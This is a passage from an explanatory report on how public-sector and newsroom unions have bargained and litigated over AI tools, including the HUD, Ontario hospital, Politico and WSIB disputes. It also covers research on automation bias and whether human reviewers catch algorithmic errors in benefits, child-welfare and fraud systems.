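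Locals should proofread one clause before they use it. It would bar the use of AI in hiring unless an assessment showed that the program "will not lead to unbiased selections", but AFGE must have meant "biased". An arbitrator might overlook the mistake, but an agency's lawyer might insist on the literal wording.

AFGE's clauses would not require a person to approve an AI decision about a member of the public. They would keep AI from replacing the official who decides whether to discipline an employee, but they offer no such protection for a veteran's or retiree's benefits claim. The promise to augment employees' work might help indirectly, but an agency could argue that a tool that denies claims augments the work of the staff who handle the rest.

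AFSCME, which represents many state and local employees, also focuses mainly on employees. In *Intro to Bargaining Over AI*, a presentation for the union, Jenny Ho warns that replacing human judgment without proper oversight can have devastating effects, for example in benefits decisions. Yet most of the bargaining priorities she lists concern employees, such as preventing AI from replacing workers, limiting surveillance, protecting employee data and bringing new AI-related jobs into the bargaining unit. Some, such as consulting the union during procurement, could also help the public.

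The unions' templates for requesting information may be more useful to applicants than their model clauses. AFGE's template requests a list of the agency's AI programs, the work each one does, its version number, its starting date and any guidance from the vendor, but not how often the programs are wrong. It cites the federal statute that entitles unions to certain information and requests a reply within 14 days.

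AFSCME's template includes requests for studies of a system's accuracy and for the process by which someone can override its decisions. If Ruth's union sent both requests to her agency and got a vague answer, it would learn that the agency had no real plan for correcting wrongful denials. The union could then propose a clause to fill the gap. If the agency refused to answer, the union could ask a labor board for help.

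## What happened when unions took AI disputes to a labor board or arbitrator?

One federal union took a dispute over new software to a labor board and waited two years for a ruling. AFGE's Council 222 represents employees of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), including call center staff at the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages. After the June 2024 ruling, AFGE announced that the FLRA had ordered HUD to return to bargaining because it had refused to bargain over "artificial intelligence (AI) data rights" for nearly 600 employees. The ruling, FLRA's *Decision on Motion for Summary Judgment*, does not mention AI.

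### Three years at the housing department

The project was a new platform to replace the software call-center staff used to keep track of customers. HUD told the union about the plan, and talks over its effects on employees started in the summer of 2021. By AFGE's account, the two sides settled some points that year. The union then asked for more information, including the statement of work, which describes what a contractor has to deliver. HUD refused to hand it over until the parties met with a mediator.

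AFGE says the documents showed that HUD planned to expand its use of AI in the call centers and eventually replace some employees' work with it. Employees would help train the models, and contract language called for putting the resulting data in public repositories that anyone could use. The union demanded to bargain over this, and the talks broke down. The main dates in the ruling are:

- February 2, 2022: HUD's negotiator gave the union until February 11 to submit new proposals.
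- February 11, 2022: The union submitted six.
- April 22, 2022: HUD replied that the proposals were late and that it had no duty to bargain over them.
- June 7, 2022: The union filed an unfair labor practice charge.
- July 28, 2023: An FLRA regional director issued a formal complaint, with HUD's answer due by August 22. HUD never filed one.
- December 5, 2023: The FLRA's General Counsel, who prosecutes these cases, asked for judgment without a hearing.
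- June 25, 2024: Richard Pearson, an administrative law judge, ruled against HUD.

Under the FLRA's rules, an agency that doesn't answer a complaint admits everything in it. HUD didn't answer, so it admitted that it had negotiated without intending to reach an agreement. The judge added that HUD had acted deceptively by inviting new proposals and then refusing to resume negotiations, and in bad faith by putting its own last offer into effect.

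The union won largely because HUD missed a deadline, and nobody argued before the judge about whether an agency must bargain over AI. The complaint contained one broad accusation and didn't mention the union's six proposals, so HUD's failure to respond didn't count as an admission about any of them.

That mattered when the judge chose a remedy. The General Counsel wanted an order requiring HUD to bargain over all six proposals. HUD objected to one that would spend any savings from the project on cash awards and pay increases, arguing that the savings were speculative and that its appropriations didn't allow such spending. Another proposal covered unspecified "advanced technologies" and technical aspects of FHA Catalyst, a separate project that the parties had excluded from the talks. The phrase "advanced technologies" is the closest the ruling comes to AI.

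Pearson refused to order bargaining over the six proposals. He reasoned that HUD had agreed to consider proposals it hadn't yet seen, but had never agreed that they were negotiable. He ordered HUD to resume talks if the union asked. HUD would have to consider and discuss the proposals, but it could still object that any of them fell outside its duty to bargain. The union would then need a separate proceeding to settle that question. HUD also had to post a notice about the violation for 60 days and email it to employees.

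The order did not require HUD to stop using the new platform. The FLRA can make an agency undo a change made without bargaining, but it considers how much that would disrupt the agency's work. HUD had agreed to "post-implementation bargaining", which means negotiating over software that is already in use. The union would have had more leverage before the launch, when HUD still needed to finish the talks to go ahead.

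AFGE's announcement may be right about what the union wanted to discuss, since AI may well have been its main concern by 2022. But another union could not rely on the ruling to show that agencies must bargain over AI. The ruling's value as precedent is also limited because it was a judge's recommended order, not a decision by the FLRA's members. James Flynn, the council's chief negotiator, called the ruling a "huge win" but said more cautiously that it brought federal agencies "one step closer" to involving unions in AI.

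### A second demand, this time about AI

Council 222 raised AI directly in another dispute a month before the ruling. On May 21, 2024, HUD met with the union to discuss AI and showed it a draft message to employees. When the union asked, HUD confirmed that it had turned on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the meeting program Teams. On May 24, Flynn (2024) responded with *Cease and Desist/Demand to Bargain the implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, demanding that nothing change until the parties had finished bargaining.

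An agency can introduce AI through an update to software it has used for years, and the union may find out only afterward, because someone thinks to ask. A clause requiring notice of "new systems" might not cover such an update.

Flynn's memo listed 40 preliminary proposals. Many match AFGE's model clauses, including the one with the mistake about "unbiased selections". Others reflect the call-center dispute. They would bar HUD from digitally copying employees' "human intelligence, or problem-solving abilities" and require it to spend any documented savings from AI on awards or raises for employees who had helped generate the models or data. In the call-center case, HUD had objected to a similar proposal about savings.

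Some of the proposals, including AFGE's one-year pilot and joint committee, could have helped people who call HUD about a mortgage. The proposals would also have required HUD to treat the introduction of AI as a factor beyond employees' control when evaluating their performance, which might have given employees more time to deal with a confusing answer from the AI. But none of the 40 proposals would have required a person to check what an AI system told a caller.

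The June ruling didn't address this second demand. Even in the call-center dispute, Pearson gave HUD 30 days to report its steps toward compliance but set no deadline for finishing the talks. An order to bargain also helps employees only while they have federal bargaining rights, which many lost in 2025.

### Why an Ontario board refused a new AI clause

Ontario hospital employees cannot legally strike, so stalled contract talks go to interest arbitration. On August 17, 2026, an arbitration board ruled on a request from the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) for advance notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI.

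A three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston rejected a proposal to add language on AI to a hospital contract, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The contract covers 14,000 allied and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals. The board saw no need for new language because it found the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to capture changes related to AI.

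Interest arbitrators commonly reason this way. Canadian boards generally try to reproduce the deal the parties would have reached themselves, so a union that wants a new term usually has to show why the existing terms are inadequate. AI was also one of about 20 non-wage issues that OPSEU brought to the board.

The same reasoning could help OPSEU later. Suppose a hospital buys software that screens X-ray images before a technologist sees them, and doesn't notify the union. OPSEU files a grievance under the technological-change article. The hospital might reply that the article was meant for machines and doesn't cover a software subscription. OPSEU could then cite the board's finding that the article extends to AI.

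The hospital might also point out that OPSEU asked for AI notice in 2026 and didn't get it. Arbitrators sometimes treat a failed proposal as evidence that the contract doesn't contain the right. But the board denied this proposal because it thought the contract already covered the subject, and the union could use that interpretation to support its case.

OPSEU would still have to show that the hospital broke the article, which could cover AI-related changes without requiring notice of every use of AI. OPSEU's proposal would have required a hospital to give notice as soon as it anticipated using the technology. Articles on technological change often apply later or to fewer events, such as after management has decided to proceed or when the change threatens jobs. If this one does too, a small trial of the X-ray software might not require notice. A future grievance arbitrator would also interpret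 the article independently, although the board's finding would probably carry some weight.

Winning that grievance wouldn't ensure that a technologist checked the images. Notice gives the union a chance to ask questions, such as how often the software misses a fracture, but a patient would benefit only if the answers led the hospital to change something.

The board issued its award more than 16 months into a contract that runs from April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2027. It had held hearings in March 2026 and met privately between May and July. OPSEU then had about seven and a half months before the contract expired and the union could ask again. OPSEU's president, JP Hornick, says the union has people working on AI bargaining guides in almost every area it represents.

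The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), which represents nearly 310,000 Ontario workers, wants employers to keep AI under human control and to promise that no employee will be subject to a decision made entirely by AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter. CUPE's 2025 bargaining guide argues that no single AI clause can protect workers, so locals should review the whole contract and strengthen it over several rounds of bargaining. The hospital award supports that advice because the article that mattered in that case doesn't mention AI.

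### The Politico arbitration

In November 2025, an arbitrator applied contract terms written for AI, which the HUD and Ontario rulings had not done. The employer was Politico, a private news company. No statute like section 7106 reserved technology decisions to Politico's management, so the case offers little guidance on what a government must bargain over. It is still useful because the arbitrator had to decide whether an employer had kept a promise of human oversight.

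Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024 through their union, the PEN Guild. The contract had two main AI safeguards. Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering had to be "in compliance with POLITICO's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight" (quoted in Tani, 2025, *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*).

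The union challenged two products. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report Builder, which Politico built with the company Capitol AI, let paying subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's journalism.

Some of the mistakes were obvious. Staff asked Report Builder what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about. Neither group exists, but the tool produced a plausible answer for both, describing the weavers as worried about data privacy and the plumbers as supporting a tax break on tips. Another report discussed the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, years after the Supreme Court had overturned it. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration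 Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025).

Politico said that Report Builder was a test version and worked more like a search engine for existing articles than a replacement for reporters. Politico had corrected some of the errors, including the one about *Roe*. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays a report from the hearing transcript that managers considered the experimental tools exempt from Politico's normal editorial standards.

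NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an account by the winning side, reports that the arbitrator rejected that defense and found violations in both products. Politico had posted the live summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and had not corrected their factual errors. Report Builder had produced 500-word reports with headlines and citations to journalists' work, and no editor reviewed them. Politico had not given the union the required notice or opportunity to bargain over either product.

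The arbitrator wrote that AI was the "clear winner" if the goal was speed at the cost of accuracy and accountability. If accuracy and accountability were the baseline, he thought AI as Politico had used it could not yet rival human work. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, that the media business was changing, and that Politico had to "adapt quickly".

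### What could a public union take from the Politico ruling?

Politico's oversight clause was about as vague as Pennsylvania's. The quoted words don't name a reviewer, set a minimum review time or specify whether the reviewer may reject the AI's work. The union still won because nobody had edited either product's output. If Ruth's supervisor mailed 200 AI-written denials without reading them, her union could cite the ruling to argue that a general promise of oversight is enforceable when nobody has reviewed the AI's work.

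The ruling would help much less if the supervisor had opened each denial for 18 seconds. Politico didn't claim that an editor had glanced at every report, so the arbitrator didn't have to decide how careful a review must be. An agency that wants to defend a weak review process therefore has good reason to record that someone opened every file.

The clause also held AI to existing standards, so the arbitrator could compare a summary with the newsroom's style guide instead of inventing a test for good AI. A benefits office has similar standards in its eligibility rules and case-review manuals. If Ruth's contract required AI recommendations to meet the same standards as a caseworker's decision, her union could show an arbitrator a denial that counted a pay stub twice and the rule against it.

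Calling the tool a "beta" didn't protect Politico, because subscribers were receiving its reports and the contract applied to the tool's actual use. Government agencies often call new tools pilots. A public-sector union could make the same argument about a pilot that affects real applicants, but its case would be stronger if the contract clause explicitly mentioned pilots and tests.

The Politico award interprets only one contract, so it doesn't bind other arbitrators. A state agency could also argue, as Politico could not, that the legislature had barred the contract from restricting the agency's use of technology. That argument might prevent an arbitrator from enforcing a similar clause in Washington State, where the law prohibits bargaining over technology for many state employees.

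### Ending the tools took longer than the ruling

The arbitrator found the violations on November 26, 2025, but did not order Politico to shut the products down. The company and the union negotiated over a remedy for several months. In May 2026, NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that Politico would close Report Builder and would not bring back Live Summaries.

The Politico result was the strongest of any of the disputes because it removed the tools entirely, but it depended on Politico's consent. If the union had applied less pressure or the product had been more profitable, the company might have offered to have an editor check a sample of reports and kept selling the rest.

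The union says it filed its first grievances over both products in August 2024. That date can't be right for Report Builder, which the union had earlier said went live in March 2025. The Live Summaries dispute reached a ruling about 15 months after the first grievance and a final settlement after about 21 months. Report Builder apparently remained available until the settlement, so subscribers could have used it for more than a year.

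### Claims for injured workers in Ontario

A pending dispute at Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB), which decides whether people hurt at work receive compensation, is much closer to Ruth's situation. The employees' union has filed grievances over the WSIB's AI plans. It says management broke the collective agreement by finalizing those plans and a set of office closures without first involving the union. The Safety Mag's *AI chatbot will replace call centre jobs at WSIB, union alleges* describes both sides' positions.

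Harry Goslin, the union's president, says the WSIB is developing a chatbot to replace at least 30% of the customer service representatives who answer its phones. The WSIB would neither confirm nor deny this to The Safety Mag. Goslin also says the WSIB plans to use technology from Owl.co, an AI claims company, to change how staff decide claims. The WSIB says its claim-summary tool is meant to reduce administrative work and is unrelated to the office closures, which the union says have affected 566 employees.

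A summary tool can still influence the decision. If it left out a doctor's note linking a back injury to the job, an adjudicator who relied on it might deny a valid claim. In a case study published by the software supplier Guidewire, the WSIB's chief operating officer called its AI "a co-pilot" for adjudicators working on complex claims. Goslin describes the union's grievances as focused on consultation and notice. A ruling for the union could force the WSIB to share its plans but leave open whether the summaries are accurate.

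The union's grievances go to the province's Grievance Settlement Board, which Goslin says is so understaffed that scheduling a hearing takes 18 months to two years. By the time a hearing starts, the WSIB could have trained staff on the new system, closed the old offices and come to depend on the software. Goslin also says the union has had to appeal the WSIB's denials of its freedom-of-information requests.

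In California, SEIU Local 1000 (2026), a union of state employees, has filed an unfair practice charge over contract talks that spring. The subjects it had raised included AI protections, health costs, telework, mandatory overtime and workload. The charge presents only the union's side. Even if the union wins, the ruling may not address AI specifically, as happened to AFGE at HUD. A labor board can find that an employer bargained in bad faith without considering whether each proposal had merit.

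### How much did each ruling change?

| Dispute | Time taken | Result | Did the ruling correct a decision about a member of the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUD and AFGE Council 222 | Just over 24 months from charge to ruling | HUD had to resume talks but could keep the software | No |
| Ontario hospitals and OPSEU | More than 16 months from the contract's start date to the award | The board refused the AI notice clause but read the existing article as covering AI | No |
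| Politico and the PEN Guild | About 15 months from first grievance to ruling, and about 21 to the settlement | The arbitrator found violations, and Politico later agreed to end both tools | No |

The periods aren't strictly comparable. The Ontario board was writing a contract, and its 16 months include the parties' negotiations before arbitration. Part of the HUD delay came from the FLRA, which took almost 14 months to issue a complaint after receiving the charge. HUD didn't contest the accusation, so a case with disputed facts could have taken even longer.

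No ruling changed a decision about a caller, a patient or a reader. That isn't surprising, since the HUD and Ontario cases were about what the parties had to negotiate and what their contract should say. At Politico, readers benefited when the tools shut down, but the union's account doesn't mention an order to contact subscribers who had already received a false report.

In a benefits office, the delay could do more damage. Federal rules normally give a household 90 days to appeal a SNAP decision. Suppose Ruth's union filed a grievance the day her agency began sending denials that no employee had read, and won 15 months later, as quickly as the Politico journalists did. The first families denied would have lost their right to appeal about a year earlier, and an order to review future denials wouldn't help them.

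A union could try to prevent this when it writes the clause. The postal contract of 1990 let the unions challenge a new work standard before the Postal Service imposed it. A benefits contract could similarly delay an AI tool until an arbitrator had resolved any dispute over the review process. Many agencies would reject such a term because a single grievance could hold up an expensive project for a year or more. They might more readily accept a hearing within 30 days.

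Ruth's union could also ask for a remedy for the applicants. If the agency broke the review clause, it would have to identify every denial that no caseworker had read, review those files, and send each family a new notice and a new appeal deadline. The agency might object that this concerns the public's benefits rather than working conditions, and in some states it could refuse to discuss it. But if it agreed, an arbitrator would have written authority to order this remedy for the families, whom a normal labor remedy leaves out.

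## Do people placed in the loop catch AI errors?

An arbitrator can order an agency to have a caseworker read every denial, but that won't help families if the caseworker approves the AI's mistakes. Researchers have studied this problem for decades as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. If a caseworker signs a denial that the pay stub in front of her contradicts, she makes an error of commission. If she overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject correct advice from a machine.

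### Green's case against human oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others let a person depart from the machine's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other relevant information.

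Green argues that none of these policies works reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button. Giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. None of the policies Green surveyed defined "meaningful" oversight.

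Green's second objection is that these policies shift blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the technology were more responsible than those who operated it. San José's offer to make employees "ultimately responsible" for their work carries a similar risk.

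Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval. He doesn't want them to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. His criticism is about a person's judgment in each decision, which he distinguishes from task forces and other bodies that govern algorithms collectively. It therefore applies to Pennsylvania's promise that workers will review AI outputs, but much less to a committee like Heartland's, which can examine a vendor's contract.

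### Allegheny County's faulty risk scores

Green mentions one study in which government employees did override many of an algorithm's errors. The employees were hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated from public records. Staff could disregard the score but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report in the highest-risk group.

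The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study what staff did when the scores were wrong. They compared the scores that staff saw on 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 with the scores that the tool should have shown.

Staff were best at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since after an investigation social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with only 15% of the others.

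They were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and only slightly fewer, 57%, of those it had marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't include, so not all of these investigations were errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff caught the errors they did. Staff heard the call itself, could look up the original records and had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study looked back at past cases, so it couldn't establish which of these reasons mattered most. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

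A second group of researchers studied whether staff made the tool's decisions fairer, and published their first results in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). After the county sent them better data, they reran the calculations for 35,697 records of children in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). If the county had investigated every child the tool labeled high risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which cut the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1.

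That is a large reduction compared with full automation, which the county never tried. The gap had been 7.8 points before the county began using the tool, so staff mostly kept the tool from making it worse. In the original data, the tool alone seemed 4.5 points more accurate than staff, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

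The protection may weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions before the tool was introduced. Following the score more closely isn't necessarily worse, since the score is often right. But if a benefits office replaces its experienced caseworkers with people who have only worked with the tool, it may lose the staff best able to question the tool's output.

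More recent evidence shows that workers can do better with an algorithm than without one. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child-protection workers had access to an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Access reduced child injuries by 29% and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Workers with access paid more attention to other information that the algorithm had highlighted. An agency could reasonably cite this result against a union that wanted to keep a tool out altogether.

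### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The experiment closest to Ruth's job tested people who help families apply for SNAP. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues asked 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions each about California's rules (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer from a chatbot beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

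Caseworkers in the control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. On the questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 points from a base of 38%. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% without a suggestion to about 30% with a wrong one.

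They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, almost zero. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, regardless of its quality. Even when the chatbot was always right, they got only 65% of the hard questions correct because they rejected many of its answers. A contract that lets Ruth override her tool would therefore let her fix some errors and introduce others.

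The test was harsher than real casework in some ways. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and 37% failed an attention check. Ruth could consult a manual or call the applicant, but only if she had time. Participants spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question, almost the same with the chatbot as without it.

### Teachers, radiologists and programmers

Professionals in other fields have made similar mistakes, even when they could see the evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a student's grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list beside the grade marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out that the fair grade was either 8 or 2. Some teachers believed a colleague had given the grade, and others believed an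 AI system had.

The label made no significant difference when the grade was too generous, but when it was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI left it further from the fair grade, by an average of 1.59 points compared with 1.38 under the human label. The researchers used a regression to estimate the label's effect at 22%. Grading differs from benefits work, but a grade that is too low resembles a wrongful denial, the error a review clause most needs to catch.

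An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 of them read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Some AI errors are hard to see because the output looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. The agent sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some misread the evidence when they found it. A caseworker could similarly miss an error in a well-written denial notice.

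Reviewers can also adopt an AI tool's biases. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people choosing job candidates showed little bias when they chose alone, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations around 90% of the time. A caseworker's review therefore can't replace testing the tool for bias.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that didn't find it used experts doing something close to their real job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias at 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US military academy. Participants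 gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have lowered both rates.

Expertise alone can't explain the results, however, because the caseworkers, teachers and radiologists were experts too. Allegheny County's staff differed in that they made real decisions about real children and had heard a phone call that the algorithm had not used. Ruth has a similar advantage because she interviews applicants. If her agency gave the interviews to a chatbot and left her with only the file, she could still comply with a review clause, but she'd have much less to compare the tool's recommendation with.

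### Michigan's fraud cases with and without staff

Michigan's MiDAS system allows a rough comparison between automated decisions and decisions with a person somewhere in the process. The software searched the records of employers and unemployed workers for signs of fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that many people had no reason to check, gave them ten days to respond and notified them that the state had charged them with fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

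The 93% error rate in the state's first review covered only cases that the computer had handled alone. The state then turned to 28,000 cases in which employees had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed about half of these and reversed 44%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The drop from 93% to 44% suggests that the employees helped, but the state did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and staff may have handled cases that had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The 44% figure also comes from only halfway through the review, and a reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 5% of the reversals, for example, the agency found that it had never overpaid the claimant, so a fraud finding was legally impossible (State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

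Even on the most favorable reading, staff were involved in thousands of accusations that the state later withdrew. The state's description of "some" staff involvement doesn't show what employees did. One might have investigated a claimant for an hour, while another might only have mailed a letter. A clause that promises human involvement without defining it could lead to similarly uneven involvement.

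Michigan later passed a law requiring human verification before the agency could find that someone had committed fraud, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The agency also stopped using the software to issue fraud findings and had employees investigate and decide the cases instead. The second change is stronger because employees who investigate a case have to gather evidence before reaching a conclusion, instead of starting with the computer's answer as they would when verifying a finding. The people MiDAS had accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

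### Robodebt's ignored warnings

In Australia, employees recognized that an automated system called Robodebt was wrong, but the government kept using it for years. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year.

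Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging his income over the year would make it look as though he had earned A$1,000 every two weeks, even while he was out of work. The system could then flag him for hiding income. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

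A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its findings on the robodebt scheme in July 2023. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), the commission's report describes public servants whose superiors ignored their honest warnings. As early as 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the agency that would run the scheme, had reservations about proposing it without testing. Other employees told the commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

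In anonymous submissions to the commission, some frontline staff also said that they and their bosses had known the debt collection was illegal (Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, quotes a welfare office employee who told her "we all tried to tell them". The union has an interest in showing that its members spoke up, but the commission's report supports the general account.

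The warnings failed because the people who gave them had no power to stop the scheme, and those who did chose to continue it. Better training in spotting errors wouldn't have changed that. A right to correct individual cases wouldn't have been enough either, because the method itself was faulty and would have kept producing thousands of false debts while employees canceled a few.

A union contract could have addressed part of this problem, for instance by giving employees a protected way to report patterns of errors and requiring a senior official to answer in writing. A government would less readily accept a clause that suspended the system until someone had investigated. Without such a clause, the staff might only be able to go public or resign.

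### What does a reviewer need?

The studies and failures suggest that five working conditions affect whether a review is useful. Unions have long bargained over most of them, usually to protect employees.

A reviewer needs time first, because she can't use her other advantages without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a denial takes Ruth one click and rejecting it takes a page of explanation, a high quota will push her toward accepting.

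An experiment at Colorado's labor department also suggests that time pressure matters. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight unemployment adjudicators drafted follow-up questions for old claims, sometimes with an AI tool and sometimes without. The tool saved an average of four seconds and didn't significantly improve the questions. But quality reviewers preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool to those the state had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. One possible reason is that the trial had no backlog. The adjudicators may also have been unusually skilled or taken more care because researchers were watching, so the result doesn't prove that having more time made the difference.

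Unions commonly negotiate over workload. The postal unions could challenge a new time standard before an arbitrator, and California's firefighters won the right to bargain over how layoffs affected the workload of those who remained. A federal agency can refuse to negotiate the number of cases it expects from each employee, so not every union can bargain for a caseload limit. Where a union can, a limit on Ruth's caseload would make her day easier and let her review each application more carefully.

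Training helps, but less than agencies might hope. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and told to verify the machine's work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who had received a warning said afterward that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but noticing that a tool makes errors is easier than finding the error in a particular case. The experience of Allegheny County's staff suggests more demanding training, in which new caseworkers decide cases without the tool before they start to review its advice. A union could extend older technological-change clauses, which already provide for paid training, to cover this kind of practice.

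There is only weak evidence that seeing an AI tool's reasons helps people catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. In Allegheny County, the score came with no explanation, but staff could see the underlying records. A link to the exact pay stub and the rule the tool applied would probably help Ruth more than a paragraph about why it recommended denial, because she could check the pay stub and the rule herself. A union could present such links as tools its members need for their work, though an agency might call providing them a decision about technology.

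Staff also need to be able to use their authority to override in practice. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk cases, and staff still dismissed about a third of them. Requiring approval doesn't have to make overrides impossible, but a supervisor who resents the delay could make them rare. The order of the steps matters too. Green considers it promising to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. Ruth would then have to explain why she changed her mind instead of why she disagreed with the algorithm. This would take longer, and an agency that bought the tool to save time might see little point in it.

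The last condition is protection from punishment. The experiments didn't threaten anyone's job, so they can't show how fear affects a reviewer, but the Robodebt accounts show employees who found that speaking up hurt them or achieved nothing. Discipline is one of the most common subjects in union contracts. St. Paul's teachers, for example, can't lose their jobs solely because of AI data. Complete immunity might backfire, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on machines when they had to answer for their decisions. Ruth's employer could reasonably require a reason for each override, as long as it didn't punish her when an honest override turned out to be wrong.

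The protection should also cover how managers evaluate Ruth's work. If she rejects 8% of recommendations while her coworkers reject 2%, her supervisor may conclude that she is slow or difficult, when she may be the only one reading the files. A contract could require the agency to check a sample of her rejections before holding her rejection rate against her.

### Two minutes or ten?

Suppose the tool in Ruth's office recommends 1,000 denials a week and 5% are wrong, so 50 families are about to lose food aid they should receive. If caseworkers catch 20% of the errors when they spend two minutes on a file and 60% when they spend ten, 40 families would wrongly lose aid each week under the shorter review and 20 under the longer one. These detection rates are invented for the example, and an agency would have to measure its own.

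| | No review | Two minutes per file | Ten minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
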